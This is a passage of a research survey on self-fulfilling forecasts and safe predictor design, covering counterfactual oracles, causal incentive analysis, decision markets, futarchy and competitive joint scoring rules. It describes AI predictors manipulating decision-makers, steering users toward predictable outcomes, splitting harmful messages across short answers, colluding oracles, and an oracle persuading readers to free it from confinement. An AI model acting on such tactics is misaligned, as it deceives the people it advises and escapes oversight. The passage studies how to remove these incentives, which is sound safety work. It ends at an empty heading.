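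In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 30% if the newspaper publishes nothing. The table compares the expected quadratic scores of four answers.

| Answer | Score if people read it | Score if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 100% | 0.89 | −0.40 |

An ordinary predictor that maximised its score would announce 100%, as before. A counterfactual oracle receives only the scores in the last column, so it answers 30%. A lower erasure rate shrinks all of these scores in proportion, so the best answer stays the same.

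Armstrong and O'Rourke test the design by assuming, pessimistically, that some answer would persuade its readers to release the oracle from confinement. That answer earns the oracle nothing, because either people read it after the oracle has received a reward of zero or nobody reads it. The argument fails if the oracle can tamper with the automatic scorer or has goals beyond its own question.

### What unread answers cost

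With an erasure rate of 1%, a hundred questions yield one scored answer on average and have a 37% chance of yielding none. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a predictor that correctly gives events a 30% chance from one that gives them a 40% chance. Each needs about 340 scored answers, or 34,000 questions, for the difference in their average quadratic scores to reach two standard errors. Erasing half the answers would cut this to 680 questions, but people would go without half the answers they asked for.

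Erasure also restricts what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure and the scorer can measure the result.

Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle can be wrong when people read its predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6, and the only prediction that would have come true once read was 10.5. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on read ones did not, because those companies earned 30% more than predicted.

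### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a list that its designers consider safe. The list might contain just "yes" and "no", or the names of companies whose shares might do best next week, so the oracle can't give a long persuasive message.

The designers must also reward each answer separately. Otherwise the oracle could spread a harmful message over several harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so requires 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous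 message and share the reward.

An oracle limited to a short list of answers can still make self-fulfilling forecasts. If investors buy whichever share the oracle names, any of several answers could turn out to be correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The bank example fails this test because even if the list contained only 10% and 90%, both forecasts would be self-fulfilling.

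### Treating the answer as set from outside

Erasure creates a real world in which the answer has no effect. A predictor could instead reason about such a world, but it must then avoid treating its own answer as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this mistake in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box contains the prize. If the model then picks a box without knowing where the prize is, but treats the pick as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that whichever box it picked holds the prize, although the real chance is 50%.

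The remedy is to treat the pick as an intervention, a value set from outside the system. In causal notation, P(prize | pick) = 1 but P(prize | do(pick)) = 1/2. The do operator removes the influence of whatever normally causes the pick, here the expert's knowledge, and keeps only the pick's effects.

The same mistake can make a forecast look self-fulfilling when it has no effect. Suppose an analyst with access to the banks' accounts made private forecasts of runs at the weaker half of the banks, and those banks, but no others, had runs. A model trained on these records without the accounts might assign a probability of 100% to any run it forecast. If it treated its forecast as an intervention, it would assign 50%, the share of all the banks that had runs.

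Ortega and colleagues stress that this calculation requires knowing what causes what. If someone hid the prize after seeing which box the model had picked, the pick could determine where the prize was. Records of forecasts and bank runs may not be enough to show whether the forecasts caused the runs or the analyst foresaw them.

### When does a predictor have an incentive to influence its target?

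Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test based on a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A system that maximises its score can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its score. For the newspaper, the path is:

forecast → depositors' decisions → run or no run → score.

There is no incentive without such a path, whatever the numbers. When a path exists, some numbers would produce an incentive, but the actual ones may not. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on how well the designers know the causes. A predictor can also affect something it has no incentive to control. For example, a counterfactual oracle that publishes a 30% chance of a bank run still changes what depositors do.

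The counterfactual oracle breaks the causal path from its answer to its reward at a different point depending on whether a random device lets people read the answer. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* explains, the reward is always zero when people read the answer, so the world can't affect the reward, and when nobody reads it, the answer can't affect the world. The oracle therefore never has both the ability to influence the outcome and a reward for doing so.

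*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the same idea as two copies of the world with the same background conditions. People read the answer in one copy, and the answer is scored in the other. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) puts the erasures only in the world model the system uses for planning. This avoids withholding real answers, but the forecast's quality then depends on how well that model describes a world without the forecast.

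A recommender can use a similar separation. Everitt, Carey and colleagues consider a system that gets more clicks by changing users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the users' original opinions. The system then gets no reward for changing someone's opinions, but it is still rewarded for finding posts they already like. However, the incentive could return if the click model was trained on data from people whose opinions earlier recommendations had changed.

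### Bengio and colleagues' disinterested predictor

Bengio and colleagues let people read their predictor's answers, but train it without rewarding it for influencing events. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining initial beliefs with a fixed body of data. The data distinguish facts from claims, so an article predicting a bank run is evidence that someone made the prediction, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether a run will happen.

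Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning it must not favour a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. The same rule applies to choosing among saved versions of the model. Developers may not keep the version with the lowest error on live questions, since that would be the kind of outer selection loop that produced steering in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

A formal version of this requirement uses symmetry. Suppose a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the counter towards +5 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. But if the starting beliefs make each future as likely as its mirror image, with up and down swapped, a consequence-invariant predictor must give an upward move from −3 the same chance as a downward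 move from +3. It therefore can't steer towards +5, because that would require favouring upward moves from both −3 and +3.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry would still allow steering towards zero. The symmetry alone would also not exclude a bias towards predictable outcomes, because forecasts of 25% and 75% are easier to get right than forecasts of 50%. Excluding that bias depends on the broader ban on rewarding consequences. The exact posterior has all the required symmetries, but a partly trained predictor may not, so the formal requirement applies to the training process. Bengio and colleagues accept that this requirement would be hard to verify from outside.

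When people will read the answer, the predictor treats each possible announcement as an intervention and estimates what would follow. The audited code outside the predictor then chooses among the forecasts that would be accurate if announced, which for the bank are 10%, 60% and 90%. It could, for example, prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm. If no forecast would be accurate, the code can choose one that would be close.

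Under the code, the newspaper also withholds a forecast if publishing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor. Suppose the harm is a bank run and the factor is two. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 30%, the odds are 3 to 7. Publishing 10% lowers those odds, publishing 60% multiplies them by 3.5, and publishing 90% multiplies them by 21, so the newspaper could publish only the 10% forecast. If the chance without a forecast were 5%, even the 10% forecast would slightly more than double the odds, so the newspaper would publish nothing.

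### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the outside checks, using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount compared with never publishing anything. They group predictors into bands with similar training error and prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

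R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the share across all the bands is too. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

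The hard part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harms require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor to miss the danger in 100 conversational turns with each user. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power −20,000.

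But the errors might have a common cause. A predictor that could not recognise gradual psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors, and if 1% of predictors had this flaw, R would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues present their figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Still, without independence or something close to it, the case for a tiny R is much weaker.

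They argue that C is small because nothing in training points towards the dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, for instance if the blind spot came with a feature that lowers training error. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

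The approach also assumes that the outside checks would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. Checking each answer separately may not be enough. If each of 100 published answers raised the odds of harm by 10%, and the increases compounded, the odds would rise nearly 14,000-fold. The posterior could also miss a danger if the data contain too little evidence of it.

The argument covers only harms that need many coordinated errors, which is its most important limit for self-fulfilling forecasts. A single published forecast might be enough to cause a bank run, even if it is perfectly accurate. Protection against such a run comes from the predictor's estimates of how depositors would react and from the rules in the outside code, so a small C × R would give little reassurance.

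### Does the answer describe the reader's world?

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes a situation its reader is not in. Anyone who reads "30%, assuming nobody reads this" knows the assumption is false. In the bank example, the probability of a run is 24.6% once people read the answer. The error is much larger in the traffic example. If the chance of a jam were 90% without an announcement, a counterfactual oracle would announce 90%, drivers would stay away, and the chance would fall to 18%.

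How much this matters depends on what people will use the prediction for. A driver choosing a road at the last minute needs to know what traffic will be like now that everyone has heard the forecast, while a city deciding whether to warn drivers needs to know what would happen without a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes a similar point about predictions of risks, which people want so that they can prevent the predicted harm.

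Heitzig prefers forecasts that allow for their own effect, and would report a set of probabilities to avoid choosing among fixed points. Bengio and colleagues also want published forecasts to come true, but they still need the counterfactual answer because their code has to compare the risk of publishing with the risk of not publishing. Giving readers both figures when they differ would be sensible. The newspaper could say that the chance of a bank run would have been 30% without a forecast and is 10% with this one, provided its estimates accounted for how depositors would react to the whole statement.

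### Other predictors and later training runs

People can still act on a forecast after one oracle's answer is erased if they can consult another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

Suppose the newspaper keeps one backup oracle for such cases and never asks a third. The backup is rewarded only when both answers go unread, so it answers 30%, the chance of a run when no forecast is read. The first oracle is rewarded whenever its own answer goes unread. In 99% of those cases, people read the backup's 30% instead, and the chance of a run is 24.6%. The first oracle's best answer is therefore about 24.7%. Adding more backups would move that answer closer to 10%. If the newspaper kept asking until it could publish an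 answer, every erased forecast would eventually be followed by a published one. If all the oracles gave the same answer, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be consistent, so there would again be several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from.

Competing companies create this problem without intending to. If two newspapers use copies of the same model, one may erase its answer while the other publishes an identical one. The erased answer's score then reflects the published answer's effect, so training both copies on such scores could reward influence again. Erasing every copy's answer at the same time would prevent this, but rival companies would have to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several predictors to future work.

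Earlier answers can also affect later scores. A counterfactual oracle's published answers are not scored, but they may change depositors' habits and so make later unread answers easier to get right. An oracle that treats each question separately has no reason to exploit this. But if a developer compared many oracles, each in its own town, and kept the best scorers, the developer could select those whose published answers had made their towns more predictable.

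Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to learn from what happened after earlier answers. They argue that a predictor gains nothing by manipulating future data, because its own training uses only data that already exist. Their argument is convincing for a single training run, but a series of them can still form a feedback loop. If the records include the bank runs but not the forecasts that preceded them, a new predictor may treat panics its predecessor caused as evidence that the banks were weak. Recording each published forecast would help if the forecasts varied enough to reveal their effect. The ban on selection by consequences would also have to apply when a company chooses which predictors to build on between training runs.

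## Do forecasts for each possible action solve the problem?

A conditional forecast describes what would follow if somebody took a stated action, whereas a counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its answer. If a conditional forecast can influence events only by changing which action people take, it cannot change what each action would lead to.

Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified epidemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Infections are always few with distancing and many without it. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above 50% leads the government to prevent the infections, and any other forecast leads it to let them happen. But a pair of forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few with it, is correct whichever policy the government chooses.

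This works because the policy separates the forecast from the outcome. All of the forecast's influence passes through the policy, and nothing else affects both the policy and the infections. If F is the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome, separation implies

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Separation means that once we know the action, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only what causes what, and not how strongly, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when there is separation. If the forecast leads some readers to stay at home whatever the government does, the policy no longer separates the forecast from the infections. The forecast must then also be conditional on how many people stay at home.

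Forecasting each action separately also makes retraining simple. At the hospital with the 70% threshold, a model that did this would predict 20% mortality with extra care and 90% without it, and retraining would change neither figure.

Conditional forecasts are less useful for a bank run. The forecast affects the bank through its depositors, so it would have to be conditional on how many of them withdraw their money, but that number is what readers want to know. Conditional forecasts suit cases where one person or institution will choose among a few known actions.

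### Why an adviser may prefer the worse action

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a forecaster may have no reason to give it. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described an expert who believes action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 a 25% chance. The decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast and pays the expert according to the logarithmic score.

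| Forecast for action 1 | Forecast for action 2 | Action taken | Real chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1 | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | 2 | 25% | −0.562 |

The expert does better by understating how likely action 1 is to succeed, because the outcome of action 2 is easier to predict. The lie halves the chance of success, but an auditor would find nothing wrong, because the forecast for action 2 is accurate and nobody tests the forecast for action 1.

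Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make complete honesty an expert's only best strategy if the forecasts fully determine which action the decision-maker takes. Suppose two experts both give action 2 a 25% chance of success, but one gives action 1 a 10% chance and the other gives it 20%. Either honest report leads the decision-maker to take action 2, whose chance of success the experts agree on. Both experts therefore expect the same score as each other for any given one of these reports, so the rule can't give each of them a strict reason to prefer their own.

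The theorem assumes that the decision-maker never chooses at random and can observe only the outcome of the action taken. It does not rule out an honest forecast for that action, but Boeken and colleagues show that under an ordinary scoring rule even this forecast can be false. Suppose the decision-maker takes action 2 only if its forecast is above 30%. If the real chance is 25%, the expert can report 31% and expect a score of −0.571, which is better than the −0.693 expected from honesty.

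### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Traders bet on the outcome of each available action, the decision-maker uses the prices to choose, and the market refunds all bets on the actions not taken. Hanson later proposed futarchy, a system of government based on this idea. Voters would decide what they want to achieve, and the government would adopt the policies that traders judge most likely to achieve it.

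Traders can have a reason to lie even if no outcome is easier to predict than another. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a 40% chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. Her pay is the quadratic score of her forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaces.

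If she is honest, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she corrects the forecast for solar but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for the correction. She therefore has an incentive to steer the company towards the option she knows is worse.

### Sometimes taking the worse action

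Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honest forecasts for every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker must also divide each score by the probability of choosing the action she took. If she chooses the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time, she multiplies the score by about 1.05 in the first case and by 20 in the second.

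The chances and the weights cancel out, so the expert's expected score is the sum of the scores for both actions, whichever action the forecasts favour. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest report scores −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255 on average. Reporting 20% for action 1 scores −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.479, so the expert no longer gains by lying.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If she is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will neglect the rest. They have a reason to prepare equally for every question only if she might mark any of them and gives more weight to those she is less likely to mark.

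In the example, random choice lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 48.75%. The decision-maker could reduce this loss by taking the worse action one time in a thousand, but she would then have to multiply the score for that action's forecast by 1,000. Even with a weight of 20, an honest expert scores −5.8 if she takes action 2 and it fails, and −27.7 if it succeeds. The method is also hard to use when one action could be disastrous, because experts may not believe the decision-maker would ever take it.

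Most traders are more used to buying and selling contracts than to reporting probabilities. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) design contracts with the same expected payoff as a decision market based on scoring rules, though the spread of actual payoffs may differ.

### Paying the adviser by results

A decision-maker who mainly wants to know what to do can pay an adviser a share of the resulting profit. This gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best action, and the decision-maker can always follow the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask in *Decision Scoring Rules* whether such payments can also reward accurate predictions.

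They prove that, apart from some special cases, every suitable payment rule amounts to offering the adviser shares in the result, at prices that do not depend on the recommended action. Suppose each share pays $1 if the action succeeds, and x shares cost x²/4 dollars in total. The price of a further share is then x/2 dollars, which rises as he buys more. An adviser who expects success with probability p keeps buying until x/2 = p, so he buys 2p shares, which reveals p. His expected profit is 2p × p − p² = p², which is $0.25 for action 1 and about $0.06 for action 2. He therefore recommends action 1 and buys one share, which reveals that he gives the action a 50% chance of success.

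This arrangement can elicit only the expected value of the recommended action. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule can also give the adviser a strict incentive to report more, such as the chance of a particular outcome, without distorting the recommendation. For example, an adviser who earned an ordinary accuracy score for predicting the exact outcome would prefer an action certain to end badly over a better one with several possible results.

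Boeken and colleagues get around this limit by assuming that the decision-maker knows a minimum gap between the expected values of any two actions. She pays the adviser the value of the result plus an accuracy bonus smaller than that gap. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0, and the bonus is at most 0.2. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest advice then earns the adviser at least 0.5, while steering the decision-maker to action 2 earns at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. If the gap were smaller than she thought, the adviser might recommend the wrong action, but it would be worse than the best one by at most 0.2.

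When there are several advisers, the decision-maker must not let any of them bet against the project, because an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice. This restriction also makes it harder for pessimists to profit from what they know.

Rewarding an adviser according to results requires the decision-maker to define and measure what she values. It also gives the adviser a stake in what happens, which is the purpose of paying a consultant this way. But an AI system with such a stake would gain from anything that raised the measured result, including actions other than giving good advice, and question-answering systems were meant to avoid this problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes making several predictors compete.

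### When a price reflects the reasons for a choice

A decision market can mislead even if every trader is honest, because people usually have reasons for their decisions. A price conditional on an action estimates what will happen if we learn that someone took it, which can differ from what the action would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which the choice of president has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, but the risk conditional on victory still differs between candidates.

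In 2025, Dynomight revived the argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. In one of the post's examples, a company's shares would be worth $100 if its chief executive stayed, and replacing him would add $5. There is a 20% chance that the company's chair secretly hates him, in which case she will fire him and do other damage worth $40 a share. If she doesn't hate him, there is a 10% chance that she fires him.

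If she fires him, there is a 71% chance that she hates him. The market will therefore price the shares at about $76 if she fires him and $100 if she keeps him. Firing him seems to lower the share price by $24, although it would actually raise it by $5.

The chair could remove her own motives from the decision by promising to follow the market prices. Dynomight argues that this is still not enough, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin. Whoever runs the market flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price, pays $1 for each of those contracts if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin.

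Coin A is slightly better, but traders may pay more for coin B. If they discover before the decision that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, they will win. Let h be the chance that B always lands heads and r the chance that traders discover its nature in time. If the market flips B whenever they don't, a bet on B stands unless they discover that it always lands tails, so its fair price is

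h / [1 − r(1 − h)].

With h at 59%, a 5% chance of discovery is enough to make B more expensive than A. If the chance of discovery is one half, B is worth 74 cents. At the same chance of discovery, B would be worth 62 cents even if it had only a 45% chance of always landing heads. If nobody then discovered which way it lands, its higher price would cause it to be flipped instead of A, the better coin.

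### An experiment with the two coins

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, actually created this market and arranged to reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before it closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly bid coin B up to 90%. Another user created more markets to correct the price, but the gap remained.

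By the time the market closed, however, traders knew what coin B was, and the prices were right. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson calls the distortion decision selection bias and sees it as a known and avoidable problem. It arises when new information appears after traders set a price and the decision depends on that information. In the formula, the price of coin B equals its true chance of heads if r is zero, so the bias disappears if nothing new can emerge between the last trade and the decision.

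Hanson therefore recommends announcing decisions shortly before making them and letting people with inside information trade. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the organisers can hold a series of markets in which waiting is one of the options.

The forum user So8res made a related objection in the comments on Dynomight's post: a trader can rely on other people's knowledge only if her own bid will not decide the outcome. Suppose she believes that a coin has a 40% chance of heads, but accidentally raises its price from 40 to 51 cents, which is high enough for the coin to be flipped. She learns nothing about the coin from a price increase she caused herself, so she should sell. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows she is making the final bid has a reason to bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last moment to trade.

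Early prices in the experiment were badly wrong, as Dynomight predicted, but final prices were right, as Hanson would expect. However, traders in Bailey's market learned everything about coin B at a time known in advance, whereas information about a real policy arrives gradually and from many people.

Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts cannot make traders always bid their true beliefs if the market cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. Two traders might agree about everything that would happen if the bets stood but disagree about what would happen if the market canceled them. They would expect the same payout from any bet, so they would bid the same amount despite their different beliefs. As in Othman and Sandholm's theorem, the problem is that no one observes the result of the action not taken. A commenter replied that futarchy needs prices only for picking the best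 option, and that a second market covers the other case. That is a fair limit on the theorem, but the coin example shows that the prices can also pick the wrong option.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias persists even when traders are rational, because they also use decision markets to bet on how well the organisation will do under any policy. Suppose traders with good news about the organisation's general prospects tend to buy the contract for adopting a proposal. Adoption then becomes a sign of good prospects, and the proposal looks better than it is. The traders still profit when this leads the organisation to adopt a bad policy.

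### Letting dice decide

Random decisions also remove this bias, because a dice roll carries no information about anyone's motives or knowledge. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests rolling two dice and, if both show one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change policy. Traders would bet on what happens if the dice show a double one and the coin lands a given way. The market would cancel their bets in the other 35 cases out of 36, so they would need much larger stakes for the same incentive to trade. Chen and colleagues' method has a similar drawback, since it gives a rarely chosen action a very large weight.

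Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would have been adopted based on market prices, because dropping a good change is usually safer than adopting a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader pointed out that the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. Otherwise the price for "not adopted" would also reflect proposals that failed for other reasons.

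### What other markets have shown

In another experiment, Manifold used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. Tumbles fixed each move in advance, traders bet on which reply would help Manifold win the match, and Manifold played the reply with the highest price. Manifold won 4–3. This is weak evidence for futarchy, because choosing moves at random would win half of such matches.

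The newsletter argues that the coin market is as artificial as an election with carefully rigged districts, and that every system of government has flaws of this kind. It also raises the more ordinary problem that traders tie up money in bets the market may cancel. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents in a market that will run for four years and has an even chance of cancelling the bet. If savings earn 4% a year, buying the contract pays better than saving only if it is worth more than about 67 cents when the bet stands. Large pricing errors could therefore last for years.

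Some blockchain organisations have begun to use decision markets to choose among proposals, comparing the price of their token if a proposal passes with its price if it fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can push the first price above the second without creating matching value for token holders. It concludes that such a system needs human reviewers and can't yet be both automatic and open to everyone.

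## Does competition between predictors remove the gain from manipulation?

An adviser who is paid for accuracy can gain by steering a decision-maker towards the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson proposes hiring at least two predictors and paying each one only for beating the others. Each predictor forecasts what would follow from every available action. After the decision-maker has taken one action and seen the outcome, each predictor receives

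own score − average score of the other predictors.

Both terms are ordinary proper scores for the forecasts about the action taken. If that action has a very predictable outcome, all the predictors can score well, so none gains from steering the decision maker towards it.

The decision-maker also needs a way to handle disagreement between predictors. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker keeps only the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. If three predictors give an action a 20%, 30% and 60% chance of success, she treats its chance as 60%. This rule stops a single predictor from steering her away from a good action by understating its chance of success.

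In Othman and Sandholm's example, action 1 succeeds 50% of the time and action 2 succeeds 25%. A lone predictor gains by reporting 20% for action 1. The table shows what happens with two predictors, A and B, who report honestly except where stated.

| Forecasts | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A reports 20% for action 1 | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
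| Both report 20% for action 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A reports 60% for action 2 | 2 | −0.253 | +0.253 |

In the second row, B's honest 50% keeps action 1 ranked first. A's logarithmic score averages −0.916 and B's −0.693, so A loses 0.223. In the third row, the lie works and neither predictor loses anything, but either could gain 0.223 by switching to the truth. In the last row, A does change the decision, but loses score by doing so.

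### Why the best action wins

Hudson's main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. It concerns equilibria, which are sets of forecasts that no predictor can improve on by changing only its own. The proof has three steps:

1. An honest predictor never expects less than zero, because no rival can expect a better score than the truth earns. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every predictor expects exactly zero.
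2. No forecast makes any action look better than the best action really is. If one did, the decision-maker would take an action with an inflated forecast. A rival of the predictor with the highest forecast could then report the truth about that action without changing her choice, and would expect more than zero. This contradicts step 1.
3. No forecast understates the best action. If one did, another predictor could report the truth about it. By step 2 nothing else would look better, so she would take it, and the truthful predictor would again expect more than zero.

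In every equilibrium, therefore, all the predictors forecast the best action correctly and the decision-maker takes it.

Forecasts for the other actions may still be false, within limits. In the example, if A gave action 2 less than about an 8% chance, B could claim slightly more than 50% for it. The decision-maker would then take action 2, and the scoring rule would penalize B's exaggeration less than A's understatement. A could forecast 10% for action 2 without giving B this opportunity, although the true chance is 25%.

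Averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors, under a mild condition on the decision-maker's preferences, but it can fail with three. Suppose action 1 succeeds 70% of the time and action 2 succeeds 60% of the time, and all three predictors report 5% for action 1 and 60% for action 2. If one predictor switched to 100% and 0%, the averages would be 37% and 40%, so the decision-maker would still choose action 2, the worse action. Two predictors acting together could correct this and gain from doing so. Hudson shows that following one predictor chosen at random also solves the problem.

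A further theorem shows that only relative scores of this kind can work if the rule must treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, though the designer may add a term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Equal treatment matters because the designer then need not specify which outcomes are good. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

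### Many actions and partly random choices

A forecast can still influence events if the actions are described too loosely. Suppose a diner asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant but does not say what she would order. A predictor could forecast that she will dislike the food at one, which might lead her to order something cheap there. She could prevent this by listing every dish at every restaurant, but the list might be enormous.

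Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a list of actions efficiently by splitting it into two halves, asking for predictions of what would follow from choosing within each half, keeping the better half and repeating. A million actions take about 20 comparisons. The decision-maker can also find the best action with a single comparison if she first asks an ordinary predictor which action she will end up taking, then compares that action with all the rest. If the predicted action is not the best, she will choose a different one after the comparison, and the prediction will be wrong.

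Competition also makes it safer for the decision maker to choose partly at random, which is useful if she wants honest forecasts for several actions. She can limit the lottery to actions she would accept if she knew the truth, which the method of Chen, Kash and colleagues does not allow. Every action with some chance of being taken then gets an honest forecast, provided certain conditions hold. For example, a better forecast for an action must never remove it from the lottery.

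### The experiment

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random parameters supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences more often chose actions that looked better. Hudson designed the training to account for how each forecast would change the user's choice, so that a model without competitors would learn to manipulate the user.

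The first test compared ordinary training with two forms of competition. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

The ordinary model became the most accurate about the actions the user took. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's average benefit stopped rising at the same point. Hudson attributes this to manipulation reinforcing itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action, the more the model gains from making sure the user avoids it. Under both forms of competition, accuracy across all actions and the user's benefit kept improving.

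The second test started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecasts' influence on the choice, and it benefited the user more. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as ignoring the influence, because the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way.

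These results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts or used more than two forecasts. But the user always chose partly at random, an easier setting than the main theorem's. The experiment also provides little evidence about a model that searches for high-scoring forecasts by itself, the case that worries Hudson most. For a model trained by small adjustments, ignoring the forecast's influence already removes most of the incentive to manipulate.

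### Predictors who know different things

The assumption that all predictors share the same information is the weakest part of the proposal. Hudson's forum post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* describes a rival who knows nothing and calls every outcome equally likely. That rival's logarithmic score is always −0.693, so subtracting it from the informed predictor's score doesn't change the informed predictor's incentives. Suppose the decision-maker in the two-action example averages the forecasts. If the informed predictor reports 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2, the averages are 35% and 37.5%, so she takes action 2. The informed predictor scores 0.131 more by lying than by reporting honestly, the same gain a lone predictor would get.

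Keeping the most favourable forecast causes a different problem when honest predictors make mistakes. Suppose both predictors correctly give one action a 55% chance of a good outcome. The other action has a 50% chance, but each predictor independently reports either 40% or 60% for it, with equal probability. Three times out of four, at least one of them reports 60%, and the decision-maker takes the worse action. If she averaged the forecasts, she would do so only one time in four.

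Hudson spent much of the project looking for rules that work when predictors have private information, and now doubts that any exist. A predictor should forecast what will happen if the decision-maker chooses an action, and that choice itself reveals something about what the other predictors reported. Hudson conjectures that repeated public forecasts would bring the predictors' beliefs together, but cannot rule out that some would lie early on to mislead rivals. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda, similarly concludes that markets that pay traders without anyone checking the outcome are truthful only if the traders start from the same beliefs. It still treats market-based decisions in general as a hard problem.

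Two predictors can also divide the work instead of competing. One recommends an action and receives a share of the result, as Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest. The other forecasts that action's consequences and receives an ordinary score. Neither needs the other's information. However, the first predictor then has a stake in the measured result, and Hudson's scheme avoids giving predictors such a stake.

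### Copies and collusion

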